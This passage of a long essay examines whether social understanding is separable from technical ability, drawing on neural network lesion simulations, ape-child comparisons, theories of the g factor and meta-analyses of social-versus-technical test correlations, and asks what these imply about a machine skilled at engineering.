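In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut challenged this inference with a computer simulation of reading. A real patient known as CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. By the standard reasoning, these opposite patterns suggested separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

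Plaut used a neural network, a program made of simple connected units whose connections change strength as it learns. Plaut and Shallice had developed it two years earlier to study a reading disorder. It learned to turn the letters of 40 words into meanings, and the meanings into sounds. Each meaning was a set of features that could be on or off. Concrete words such as "flea" had many features, and abstract words such as "plea" had few.

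The network computed a word's meaning in two stages. One set of connections produced a rough version of the meaning from the word's letters. A loop of "clean-up" units then moved that version towards a meaning the network had learned. The loop helped more with concrete words, because they had more features it could use to make the correction. Abstract words depended more on the accuracy of the first stage.

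Plaut then removed connections at random to imitate brain damage. The network mostly lost abstract words when he damaged the connections from the letters, and mostly lost concrete words when he damaged the loop. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, by standard reasoning this would be evidence of a module for each kind of word. Yet both kinds of word used both parts of the network, to different degrees.

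Bullinaria replies that the two damaged parts did do different jobs, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to call them modules. That seems right but incomplete. The simulation supports the inference that some parts of the system are separate, but it undermines the further inference that those parts correspond to the categories the researcher had in mind, whether concrete and abstract words or machines and people.

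Chance may also produce opposite patterns. Malharin and colleagues trained a simpler network, with no intermediate layer between letters and meaning, and made 100 damaged copies of it. Damage to the connections from the letters usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that such opposite cases can be the two ends of a bell curve. Neuropsychologists who see many patients and publish the most striking cases could collect opposite patterns in the same way.

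Bullinaria's own simulations suggest a limit to this objection. In small networks, a single unit can matter so much that it acts almost like a module, and losing it can produce a dissociation in either direction. These accidental double dissociations disappeared in his larger networks, where each unit contributed little. A brain has many neurons, so large, repeatable differences between patients are harder to dismiss as chance than small ones.

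The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation can't serve as a general method for reliably revealing the structure of the mind, and that each case needs judging on its merits and alongside other evidence. A convincing case that social and technical ability are separate would include large differences in both directions, brain damage in consistently different places, and tests of about equal difficulty that make similar demands on language and memory.

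The network in Plaut's simulation came to handle abstract and concrete words differently during training, because this helped with the words it had to learn. Nobody programmed the difference in. One general learning process could likewise produce partly separate systems for objects and people in an adult brain. A double dissociation in adults therefore can't show whether the specialisation was there at birth.

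### A faculty that a machine could lack

When applied to machines, this view relies on the specialisation being innate. Our ancestors lived in groups where it helped to know what others wanted and whom they would support. If general intelligence had been enough for this, evolving a separate faculty would have brought little advantage. Evolution therefore had to add the faculty, and an engineer can leave it out. A machine could then be excellent at designing bridges but poor at predicting people, even if it had plenty of information about them.

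This argument leaves open whether an innate faculty is necessary for understanding people or only makes learning faster and easier. Infants have to learn about people from limited experience, while their brains are still developing. A machine with far more examples and time might learn to understand people without such a faculty.

The argument also proves less than it seems to, because the evidence for a specialised faculty is at least as good for intuitive physics as for intuitive psychology. A machine could lack the human sense of how blocks topple and still calculate whether a bridge will stand. Similarly, it may be able to predict people without the human faculty for understanding minds.

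## The case that differences among people say little about machines

Much of the evidence for general ability, and some of the evidence for a separate social faculty, comes from differences among people. There are two arguments that these differences are a poor guide to machines. The first is that people differ very little from one another compared with how much they all differ from other animals, so a machine that can do an engineer's whole job would probably be good with people too. The second is that correlations between test scores reveal too little about how any single mind works to predict whether such a machine would be good with people.

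### Humans and mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably be fatal to humanity. One of the book's online supplements, *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, answers the objection that nerds don't run the world and that many of the most successful people are charismatic politicians, chief executives or pop stars. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with both observations, but by intelligence they mean what separates humans from mice, which includes both charisma and skill at engineering. Charisma, they point out, comes from the brain, as engineering skill does.

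Suppose a mouse scores 0 and the average person scores 1,000 on both engineering and charisma, and nearly everyone is within 30 points of the average. An engineer who scores 1,030 for engineering and 970 for charisma seems lopsided to colleagues, but is about equally far above the mouse on both. A machine that scored 1,030 for engineering and 300 for charisma would be more lopsided than any human, so engineers like this one are not evidence that such a machine could exist.

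Nobody has such a scale, and the example assumes that the two skills rise together. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly build both skills into their definition of artificial intelligence, by which they mean "the whole package", but a definition doesn't show that the skills can't be separated. Flight and song both separate a sparrow from a mouse, and engineers have built aircraft that fly but don't sing. The argument holds only if one change in the brain gave humans both skills. Charisma is also mostly a matter of influence, and a machine might read people well without having any.

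### Children and apes

Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains. If a larger brain simply made people better at everything, young children should outperform apes by about the same margin on physical and social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10. They chose children who could talk but were years away from school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia.

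Each child or ape did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a reward under moving cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, and using a stick to pull in something out of reach. The social tasks included copying a solution, using an experimenter's gestures to find a reward, and working out what the experimenter was trying and failing to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

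| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children got about twice as many right on the social tasks as either kind of ape did. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved specialised social skills, which children use to acquire their culture's knowledge, including its mathematics. If so, children first pull ahead of apes in social ability, and they learn engineering later, from other people. Yudkowsky and Soares's package would then have at least two parts.

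The detailed scores are less clear-cut. Social learning makes up a third of the social score but had only three trials. In one, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The children followed her example. The Los Angeles Times article *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps* reports that the apes tried to bite and break the tube open. Without social learning, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 points to 20.

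The tie on causality also depends on a single trial, the stick task, in which 74% of the chimpanzees and 23% of the children succeeded. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. In one of these, they had to work out from a rattle which of two cups held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human speciality may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. An engineer who infers a blocked valve and a guest who infers that Lisa doesn't know about the new curtains would then be using the same ability, as Yudkowsky and Soares need for their argument.

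*Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of about the same ages, using tasks about the physical world and social tasks. At two, the children were level with the apes on the physical tasks and ahead on the social ones. By four, they were ahead on both, and their social lead had grown. The apes' physical scores were no better at four than at two.

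Critics object that these comparisons measure upbringing as well as species. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) lists five differences besides species between Herrmann's children and apes: the test setting, the procedure, their earlier practice with gestures such as pointing, how researchers recruited them, and their age. The children had spent their lives among people who pointed things out to them, and each had a parent in the room. The primatologist Frans de Waal noted in the Los Angeles Times report that the toddlers also had testers of their own species.

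Upbringing seems to affect apes' abilities. *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments* (Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer, 2011) compared apes raised in ordinary zoo or laboratory conditions with apes raised in a human-like environment with a lot of communication. The second group did better, especially at communication, and scored much like two-and-a-half-year-old children.

Herrmann and colleagues anticipated some of the criticism. They say that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether apes dealt with a human or another ape, and that the children were shyer during testing than the apes were. Tomasello and Call (2008), two members of the team, add that no evidence shows captive apes to have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones. They also point to some evidence that captive apes have more, especially from apes raised by humans, but this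 rather supports the critics.

The tasks may also be too crude to rank species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which have much smaller brains than chimpanzees. The chimpanzees beat the macaques at spatial understanding and tool use, but not on any social task. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, found that three species of lemur did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks and about as well on the social ones. One of them, the grey mouse lemur, has a brain of 1.6 cubic centimetres, compared with 368 for a chimpanzee. Brain size may matter little for social ability. But as Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge, the tasks were meant to bring out human skills and may underestimate both other primates' abilities and the differences between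 them.

Not everyone accepts that species differ in separate social and physical skills. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, argue that primate species differ mainly along one general dimension.

The animal evidence gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support, because humans are far ahead of apes in both social and technical skill, and an ability to infer hidden causes may be part of the reason. But it can't show that a machine with one kind of skill must have the other. Every human engineer learned the trade from other people, so human history contains no test of whether engineering can develop without social ability. A machine might acquire the same knowledge without understanding a teacher.

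### What correlations leave out

The second argument is based on the fact that correlations describe differences between people. Every car has wheels, so having wheels explains none of the differences in top speed between cars, but a car without wheels can't move. Similarly, if everyone had an equally strong ability to understand minds, that ability would have no effect on the correlations between tests. A machine without it could still fail at dealing with people, even if technical and social scores were closely correlated in humans.

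Correlations can also have causes that don't apply to machines. Leavens and colleagues mention that American army recruits with hookworm did reliably worse than others on early intelligence tests. An illness that lowers the scores of those who have it on every test makes the tests correlate, even if they require entirely different abilities. So what g implies about a machine depends on what causes g, and psychologists have at least four accounts of that.

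### A common resource

The simplest account is that people differ in how much they have of some resource that all thinking uses. Spearman later called it mental energy, and more recent candidates include processing speed, working memory and the efficiency of neurons. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues report in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that there is ample evidence that these matter, but that researchers have not agreed on any one of them as the cause of g.

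If this account is right, a machine as good as the best engineers would have plenty of the resource to use for understanding people. But a resource only helps processes that can use it. A faster processor makes a chess program play better, but it doesn't help the program guess its opponent's mood. The account is therefore a reason to expect good social ability only in a machine that already has some way of reasoning about people.

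### Many small processes

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate even without a common resource. Suppose the mind contains N small processes. People differ in the strength of each one, and someone who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Each test draws on a random selection of the processes, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those processes.

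Let test 1 use a fraction p₁ of the processes and test 2 a fraction p₂, and let each process have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. The variances of unrelated things add up, so the scores have variances of p₁N and p₂N. On average the two tests share p₁p₂N processes, and only these make the scores rise and fall together. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

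r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

With 1,000 processes and two tests that use half of them each, the tests share about 250 processes and correlate at 250/500 = 0.5.

In the one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Thomson's formula has the same form, with √p as the loading, where p is the share of processes a test uses. The invented matrices test, with a loading of 0.9, would use 81% of the processes, and the Faux Pas Test, with a loading of 0.5, would use 25%. They would correlate at √(0.81 × 0.25) = 0.45, the same as in the one-factor model. So the regular ratios Spearman found between his correlations would appear even if g were only overlap.

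Van der Maas and colleagues describe three objections that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to Thomson's account. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few processes. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem to have nothing in common correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, although it should weaken many at once if Thomson is right.

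If Thomson was right, a machine could do well on one kind of test while lacking some of what another requires. Suppose it had only the 810 processes that the matrices test uses, including about 200 of the 250 that the Faux Pas Test uses. If those 200 could make up for the missing ones, it would do reasonably well on the Faux Pas Test. If one of the missing processes were indispensable, such as keeping what Lisa knows apart from what the reader knows, it would fail. The correlation among people would be 0.45 in both cases. And a real machine may not be made of the same small processes as a person.

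### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose a third account, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and then help one another develop. A better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. Some of these benefits may extend from technical to social ability, or the reverse. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that abstract thinking can help people solve problems with others, and that good control over one's emotional and social life can help at school.

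Their model borrows an equation that biologists use for species living together:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing, and aᵢ sets the pace. Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach without help from the others, which van der Maas and colleagues think of mainly as a biological constraint. Mᵢⱼ measures how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows near the limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities.

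Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ and rearranging gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. In the main simulation there were 16 abilities with an average limit of 3, and every M was 0.05. A typical ability then settles where x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, which gives x = 12, four times what it would reach alone.

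Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 16 abilities whose limits were unrelated. The final scores were uncorrelated when the abilities did not help one another. When the abilities did help one another, the scores correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well, even though nothing in the model corresponded to g. In a further simulation, they removed the help and gave each person correlated limits, as in the common-resource account, and the correlations were about the same.

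The resemblance matters because the same general score reflects something different in the simulation. On the common-resource account, two people with the same general score have the same amount of the resource. In the mutualism simulation, one may have reached that score through unusually good memory and the other through unusually good language.

Mutualism has had mixed results when tested against data. If abilities become linked as they develop, the general factor should become stronger during childhood. The psychologist Gilles Gignac tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), using a sample of 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor became slightly stronger up to the age of about ten, but most or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, though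 he described important limitations of his study.

On this account, a machine that developed differently from a child could have a very different mix of abilities. In the equation, growth is proportional to the current level, so an ability that starts at zero stays there however much the others could help it. A machine with no information about people might be in that position. If it began with even a little social ability, and its abilities helped one another as children's do, getting better at engineering would raise its social ability too. But it is a big assumption that a machine's abilities would help one another in this way, because the values of M describe human development. The result about zero also deserves little weight, since it comes from this particular growth curve, and van der Maas and colleagues say that the positive correlations don't depend on that curve.

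### Overlapping processes

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed the fourth account, process overlap theory, in 2016. It is a modern version of Thomson's idea in which the overlap is no longer random. As Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain, all tests use the same pool of general processes, which makes them all correlate. Only tests of the same kind of ability also share specific processes, which produce clusters such as verbal and spatial ability.

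Conway, Kovacs and colleagues' *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) identifies the general processes as those of executive attention, which control what a person concentrates on and keeps in mind. Someone solving a matrix has to remember one rule while testing another, and someone answering the question about Lisa has to ignore what they know about the curtains and concentrate on what she knows. People who lose track easily will do worse on both.

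Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ summarises several abilities rather than reflecting a single general one, much as a stock market index summarises share prices without moving them.

This account gives the least reason to expect a machine that is good at engineering to be good with people. Technical and social scores go together partly because people's attention is limited, some people's more than others'. A machine that could keep every detail of a problem in mind would not have that limit. Any weaknesses it had would then come from the specific processes, and we could infer little from its skill at engineering about the processes it needs for dealing with people.

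### From many people to one mind

Even if psychologists knew why the tests correlate across people, they would still have to show that the same structure exists within each person. Faster typists may also be more accurate, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But when any one typist tries to type faster, they make more errors, so advice based only on the correlation across typists would be wrong.

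The Dutch psychologist Peter Molenaar has argued that a pattern across people matches the pattern within a person only under strict conditions. Roughly, the same process must govern everyone and not change over time, which rules out most learning and development. Molenaar and his colleagues also showed by simulation that a simple factor model can fit a group well even when the structure of day-to-day variation in scores differs from one member to the next.

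Denny Borsboom, another Dutch psychologist, concludes that g may describe how people differ without being anything in a particular person's head. Suppose everyone in a population were identical. Their test scores would differ only by luck, so there would be no correlations and no g, but every one of them might be able to design a bridge and comfort a friend. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, note that psychologists have long studied general mechanisms and individual differences in two separate fields, and argue that joining them requires models of how thinking works.

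The same limit applies to a general factor in the scores of different language models, because it too describes differences among models and may not correspond to anything inside any one of them.

Even other great apes may not share the human pattern of correlations. According to Wobber et al., earlier research on Herrmann's tasks found a distinct social factor in children. Bohn, Völter and colleagues tested 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans repeatedly over a year and a half (*Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, 2026). Non-social tasks correlated substantially with one another. Social tasks correlated neither with one another nor with the non-social ones, so an ape good at following a person's attention was no more likely than others to understand the person's gestures. In Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*,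 Bohn warns that the sample is small and that researchers have no tests designed for apes. But if the pattern can change between such close relatives, there is little reason to assume it holds for a machine.

A machine could still be good with people. Technical and social scores may correlate because both kinds of problem require inferring hidden causes. A machine would face the same problems, so the correlation could well hold for machines too. It might not hold if the scores correlate because of illness, schooling or the limits of human attention.

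## How closely social and technical test scores go together

People who score higher on technical tests also tend to score higher on social tests, but this correlation is much weaker than the one between different technical tests. The fullest evidence is Bryan and Mayer's meta-analysis of people-centred and thing-centred abilities, which combines 2,322 correlations from 87 studies of 24,627 people.

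The people-centred tests measured emotional intelligence (skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions), social intelligence, or personal intelligence (skill at understanding personalities). All of them had right and wrong answers, because Bryan and Mayer left out questionnaires in which people rate their own skill. The thing-centred tests measured fluid intelligence, spatial ability or mathematics. A mixed group, mostly vocabulary and reading tests, concerned both people and things. The last column of the table gives the range in which the true average probably lies.

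| Tests compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People-centred with people-centred | 0.43 | 0.39 to 0.48 |
| People-centred with mixed | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.40 |
| People-centred with thing-centred | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.34 |
| Thing-centred with mixed | 0.43 | 0.37 to 0.49 |
| Mixed with mixed | 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| Thing-centred with thing-centred | 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.78 |

People-centred tests correlate more strongly with one another than with thing-centred tests, as they would if social ability were partly separate. But the gap between 0.74 and 0.29 exaggerates the separation, because matrices, spatial puzzles and mathematics problems have a lot in common. The correlation of 0.43 between verbal tests (vocabulary and reading) and thing-centred tests is a fairer benchmark. Social scores correlate somewhat less strongly with technical scores than verbal scores do.

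The thing-centred tests were also not much like engineering. Typical ones were Raven's Matrices, the mathematics part of the American college entrance exam (the SAT) and mental rotation, and none involved finding a fault in a machine. Two of the studies even used Wechsler's Picture Arrangement, in which the solver often has to guess the motives of people in the drawings.

### Allowing for chance

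The correlations in the table are higher than the observed ones because Bryan and Mayer used Spearman's correction for measurement error. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't due to chance. Researchers usually estimate it from how strongly the answers to the test's questions correlate with one another.

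The social intelligence tests had an average reliability of 0.63. Suppose that one of them correlates at 0.21 with a matrix test whose reliability is 0.85. The corrected correlation is then

0.21 / √(0.63 × 0.85) = 0.29

So an average of 0.29 after correction means that the raw scores correlate at only about 0.2. Other reviews report similar correlations. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (Schlegel, Palese and colleagues, 2019) found an average of 0.19 across 133 samples. The earlier *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2011) found an average of 0.22 across only 11 samples that compared the two. For the Eyes Test alone, Baker and colleagues (2014) found a correlation of 0.24 with intelligence among 3,583 people.

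The correction works badly on very unreliable tests. The least reliable social intelligence score in Bryan and Mayer's data had a reliability of 0.10, and dividing by the square root of 0.10 more than triples a correlation. But Bryan and Mayer checked for extreme values and found only four, all from one study, and these made little difference to the averages.

A bigger limitation is that the correction removes only chance. Someone who reads eyes well but voices badly will get a consistently high score on the Eyes Test, and the correction treats all of that score as social ability. Spearman's comparison of Latin and French exercises allowed for this, and the same calculation is possible here. Divide the correlation between the two groups of tests by the square root of the product of the correlations within each group:

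0.29 / √(0.43 × 0.74) = 0.51

By this estimate, what the people-centred tests have in common correlates at about 0.5 with what the thing-centred tests have in common. The figure is rough because the three averages come from different sets of studies. It also depends on the assumption, which there is reason to doubt, that the people-centred tests all measure one social ability to some degree.

### Social intelligence and emotional intelligence

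Tests of social intelligence and tests of emotional intelligence correlate at only 0.23, which is no higher than their correlations with most of the thing-centred tests.

| | Social intelligence | Emotional intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Other tests of the same kind | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Each other | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Vocabulary and general knowledge | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.30 | 0.29 |
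| Spatial ability | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Short-term memory | 0.38 | −0.03 |

The 0.23 comes from only 468 people, and the true figure could plausibly be from 0.07 to 0.37. Even without it, the social intelligence column looks odd, because social intelligence tests correlate with one another about as strongly as they do with tests of fluid intelligence, and slightly less strongly than they do with tests of vocabulary and short-term memory. Critics made much the same complaint about the George Washington test, one of the tests in the data.

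Emotional intelligence tests correlate more strongly with one another. They also correlate at 0.70 with personal intelligence, although that figure is based on three correlations. When Bryan and Mayer looked for clusters, emotional and personal intelligence formed one, while social intelligence was grouped with reading and writing. There are also two kinds of emotional intelligence test. General tests correlate at 0.52 with one another, and tests of recognising emotions in faces and voices at 0.57, but the correlation between the two kinds is only 0.33.

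The name "people-centred" therefore covers several skills that may not have much to do with one another. The same is true of tests of theory of mind. *Theory of Mind Measurements* (Navarro Garcia, 2021) found that these tests were no more closely related to one another than to some tests of fluid intelligence and acquired knowledge. If social ability isn't one thing, a person or a machine could be good at some social skills and bad at others, and a single correlation with technical ability wouldn't show this.

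### How heavily emotional intelligence depends on g

To see where emotional intelligence fits in the hierarchy of abilities, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, gave 688 college students 15 tests of five ordinary abilities and six tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. A hierarchical model fitted the scores adequately, with g at the top and emotional intelligence on the level below, beside abilities such as visual processing. Emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.80 on g.

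All the emotion measures in that study came from one commercial battery, so the result might have been specific to that battery. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) repeated the analysis with 830 people and different tests, including a short form of the Eyes Test. The emotion factor's loading on g was 0.70, close to the 0.74 for fluid intelligence. A model in which g alone explained all the answers fitted poorly, so the emotion tests shared something beyond g.

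Multiplying the two loadings gives a correlation of 0.70 × 0.74 = 0.52 between emotional and fluid intelligence. That is almost the same as the 0.51 from Bryan and Mayer's averages, and much higher than 0.29. The two results aren't independent, because both samples are among Bryan and Mayer's 87 studies. The published figures differ so much because 0.29 is the correlation between two typical tests with chance error removed, while 0.5 is the correlation between the abilities behind several tests, assuming such abilities exist.

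A loading of 0.70 or 0.80 supports the view that understanding people is general ability applied to people, but with some caution. In both studies, a model with no g, in which the abilities are just correlated, also fitted the scores. Evans and colleagues also had to treat verbal reasoning as fully determined by g to make their hierarchy work, so their loading may partly measure how much the emotion tests depend on language. The three emotion tests correlated with verbal reasoning at 0.39 to 0.50, but with number and letter series at only 0.28 to 0.35.

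Hendel and Brysbaert (2026), in *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*, give an example from the test of emotional understanding. Eve's irritating neighbour moves to another state, and the test-taker has to choose whether Eve is most likely to feel regret, hope, relief, sadness or joy. Most adults can imagine the situation, but some may struggle to distinguish the words "relief" and "joy".

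### What the correlations mean for a brilliant engineer

About one person in 740 reaches a level of technical ability three standard deviations above average. If technical and social ability both follow bell curves and correlate at r, people at this level will average 3r standard deviations above the mean in social ability. Their social ability will vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

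At r = 0.29, their average is 3 × 0.29 = 0.87 and their standard deviation is √(1 − 0.29²) = 0.957. The population average of zero is therefore 0.87 / 0.957 = 0.91 of their standard deviations below their average. On a bell curve, 18% of people fall below that point. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation | Average social ability, in standard deviations | Chance of being below average | Chance of being more than 1 standard deviation below |
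|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.29 | 0.87 | 18% | 2.5% |
| 0.51 | 1.53 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.74 | 2.22 | 0.05% | less than one in a million |

If social ability were as closely tied to technical ability as thing-centred tests are to one another, only about one brilliant engineer in 2,000 would be below average with people. If the correlation between social and technical ability were 0.29, the figure would be nearly one in five, and at 0.51 it would be about one in 26.

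None of these correlations supports the idea that technical brilliance comes at the expense of social ability. Even at a correlation of 0.29, the typical person at this level of technical ability has more social ability than about four in five of the population. But their technical ability is more than two standard deviations higher than their social ability, so colleagues may well see them as lopsided. People with equally exceptional social ability would look lopsided the other way, since their technical ability would average only 0.87 standard deviations above the mean.

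Below-average social ability is also a mild weakness. About one adult in six is more than one standard deviation below average, and most of them can hold a conversation and tell when a friend is upset. A machine that couldn't predict its reviewers at all would be far below this range. The bell curve is least reliable at the extremes, where unusual development or an injury may produce more people with lopsided abilities than the formula predicts.

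### Doubts about the tests

This evidence depends on whether the social tests measure social ability. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* (Tsui, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 studies of 27 tests, with 0.70 as the lowest satisfactory reliability. Among people without a diagnosis, average reliability was 0.65 for the Eyes Test and 0.55 for the Hinting Task, in which people say what a character means by an indirect remark. About half of the tests had unsatisfactory reliability in this group, though the tests were generally more reliable with patients.

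One reason is that many of the tests are too easy for healthy adults. In one group of undergraduates, a fifth got the maximum score on the Hinting Task. When nearly everyone scores near the top, much of the small difference between people is due to luck, and the Eyes Test was more reliable in studies where scores were more spread out. Easy tests are a particular problem for the question about engineers, because they can't distinguish good social ability from superb social ability.

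The Faux Pas Test was much more reliable, at 0.89. But high reliability only means that a person's answers are consistent, and they would also be consistent if the person habitually answered no to the question about what the speaker knew.

The Eyes Test has attracted the most criticism. *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, a meta-analysis of 61 studies with 8,611 people, found that the test correlated at 0.33 with tests of emotion perception, 0.29 with other tests of theory of mind and 0.25 with vocabulary. It concluded that the test measures emotion perception more than theory of mind. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, analysed nine sets of scores, the largest from 9,267 people. If the test measured one ability, a single-factor model should have fitted the scores, but it fitted none of the nine sets well. A model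 with separate factors for positive, negative and neutral expressions also fitted poorly.

The answer key is another weak point. Higgins and colleagues describe a study in China in which more than 60% of participants chose the same incorrect word for one pair of eyes, according to the key, and fewer than 30% chose the correct one. The researchers changed the key, and it is hard to say they were mistaken, because the original answer was correct only by agreement.

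In the test's defence, Hendel and Brysbaert cite Murphy and Hall's calculation that it correlates at about 0.4 with other emotion recognition tests. So the tests have something in common, but it may not be social ability. To find out, Hendel and Brysbaert gave four emotion tests, including an improved version of the Eyes Test, to 227 adults aged 30 to 60. The participants also took tests of vocabulary and general knowledge and filled in many questionnaires.

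Scores on the emotion tests correlated with vocabulary and general knowledge. They had almost no relation to how well people said they read others, how good their social lives were, or whether they would rather work with people than with things. High scorers on a test that used short video clips were somewhat less confident in company (a correlation of −0.30). People may judge their own social lives badly, as Hendel and Brysbaert acknowledge. But the result also suggests a different explanation for the stereotype of the awkward engineer, who may prefer machines and dread parties yet still read people well.

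Of these faults, shared demands on vocabulary make social and general ability look more closely related than they are, while narrow tests and low ceilings make them look less so. Results from better tests hint at which effect is larger. Schlegel and colleagues found higher correlations with intelligence for emotion tests that were more reliable and for those that presented face, voice and body together. In *The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability*, a broad social factor, based on recognising both emotions and identities, correlated at 0.40 with a brief intelligence test in 218 people. That is about twice the usual raw figure, though the intelligence test was verbal.

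### Students and the very able

Of Bryan and Mayer's 87 studies, 58 used university students. Universities select students partly for their test scores, so students differ less in technical ability than people in general do, and a narrower range usually weakens a correlation. If u is the spread of technical ability among students as a fraction of the spread in the population, the standard correction is

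R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

Suppose, for illustration, that students have 70% of the normal spread. A correlation of 0.29 among them then corresponds to 0.40 in the population, and the chance that our brilliant engineer is below average with people falls from 18% to about 10%. The real spread differs from one university to another. A narrow range can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because it should also have weakened the correlations between thing-centred tests, which were still 0.74. It may better explain another of Schlegel and colleagues' findings, that scores on exams like the SAT had no relation to emotion recognition, because many universities choose their students by those scores.

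Abilities may go together less closely among very able people. Spearman suggested this in 1927, and psychologists call it his law of diminishing returns. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, examined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found support for it. But the samples used to standardise recent Wechsler scales in several countries showed no such effect. If the law extends to social tests, a correlation from ordinary students would understate how many brilliant engineers are poor with people. In an extreme version, understanding people requires a certain amount of general ability, and any more makes no difference.

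*Emotion Perception in Members of Norwegian Mensa* (Egeland, 2019) directly tests the extreme version. Mensa admits people with an IQ of at least 130, roughly the top 2%. Egeland showed 63 members and 101 other people 22 short films of walking figures made only of points of light, and asked whether each figure was angry, happy, sad, fearful or neutral. The members scored 0.857 out of 1 and the others 0.816, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations.

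That is close to what you would expect from the correlation of 0.19 in Schlegel and colleagues' work. The top 2% of a bell curve average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying that by 0.19 gives an expected advantage of 0.46 standard deviations on the task. The members' scores were also no more spread out than the comparison group's, so there was no sign of a group who were very bad at the task. The match is partly luck, because Egeland had no individual IQ scores and the comparison group of school students and government employees may not have been average. The members were also volunteers at a national Mensa meeting, which the least sociable members may have skipped. An IQ of 130 is also well short of three standard deviations above the mean.

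### What better data would settle

A better study would give the same people several different social tests, to separate social ability from the peculiarities of any one test. Some should use film or live conversation instead of written stories, and they should be hard enough that few people get the top score. Scoring also needs a firmer basis than agreement about the right answers. One method is to ask test-takers what a person in a filmed conversation was thinking at a given moment and compare their guesses with that person's own account. Bryan and Mayer left out such tests of empathic accuracy because they knew of no suitable one that researchers had compared with other ability tests. The technical side should include mechanical and engineering problems as well as matrices.

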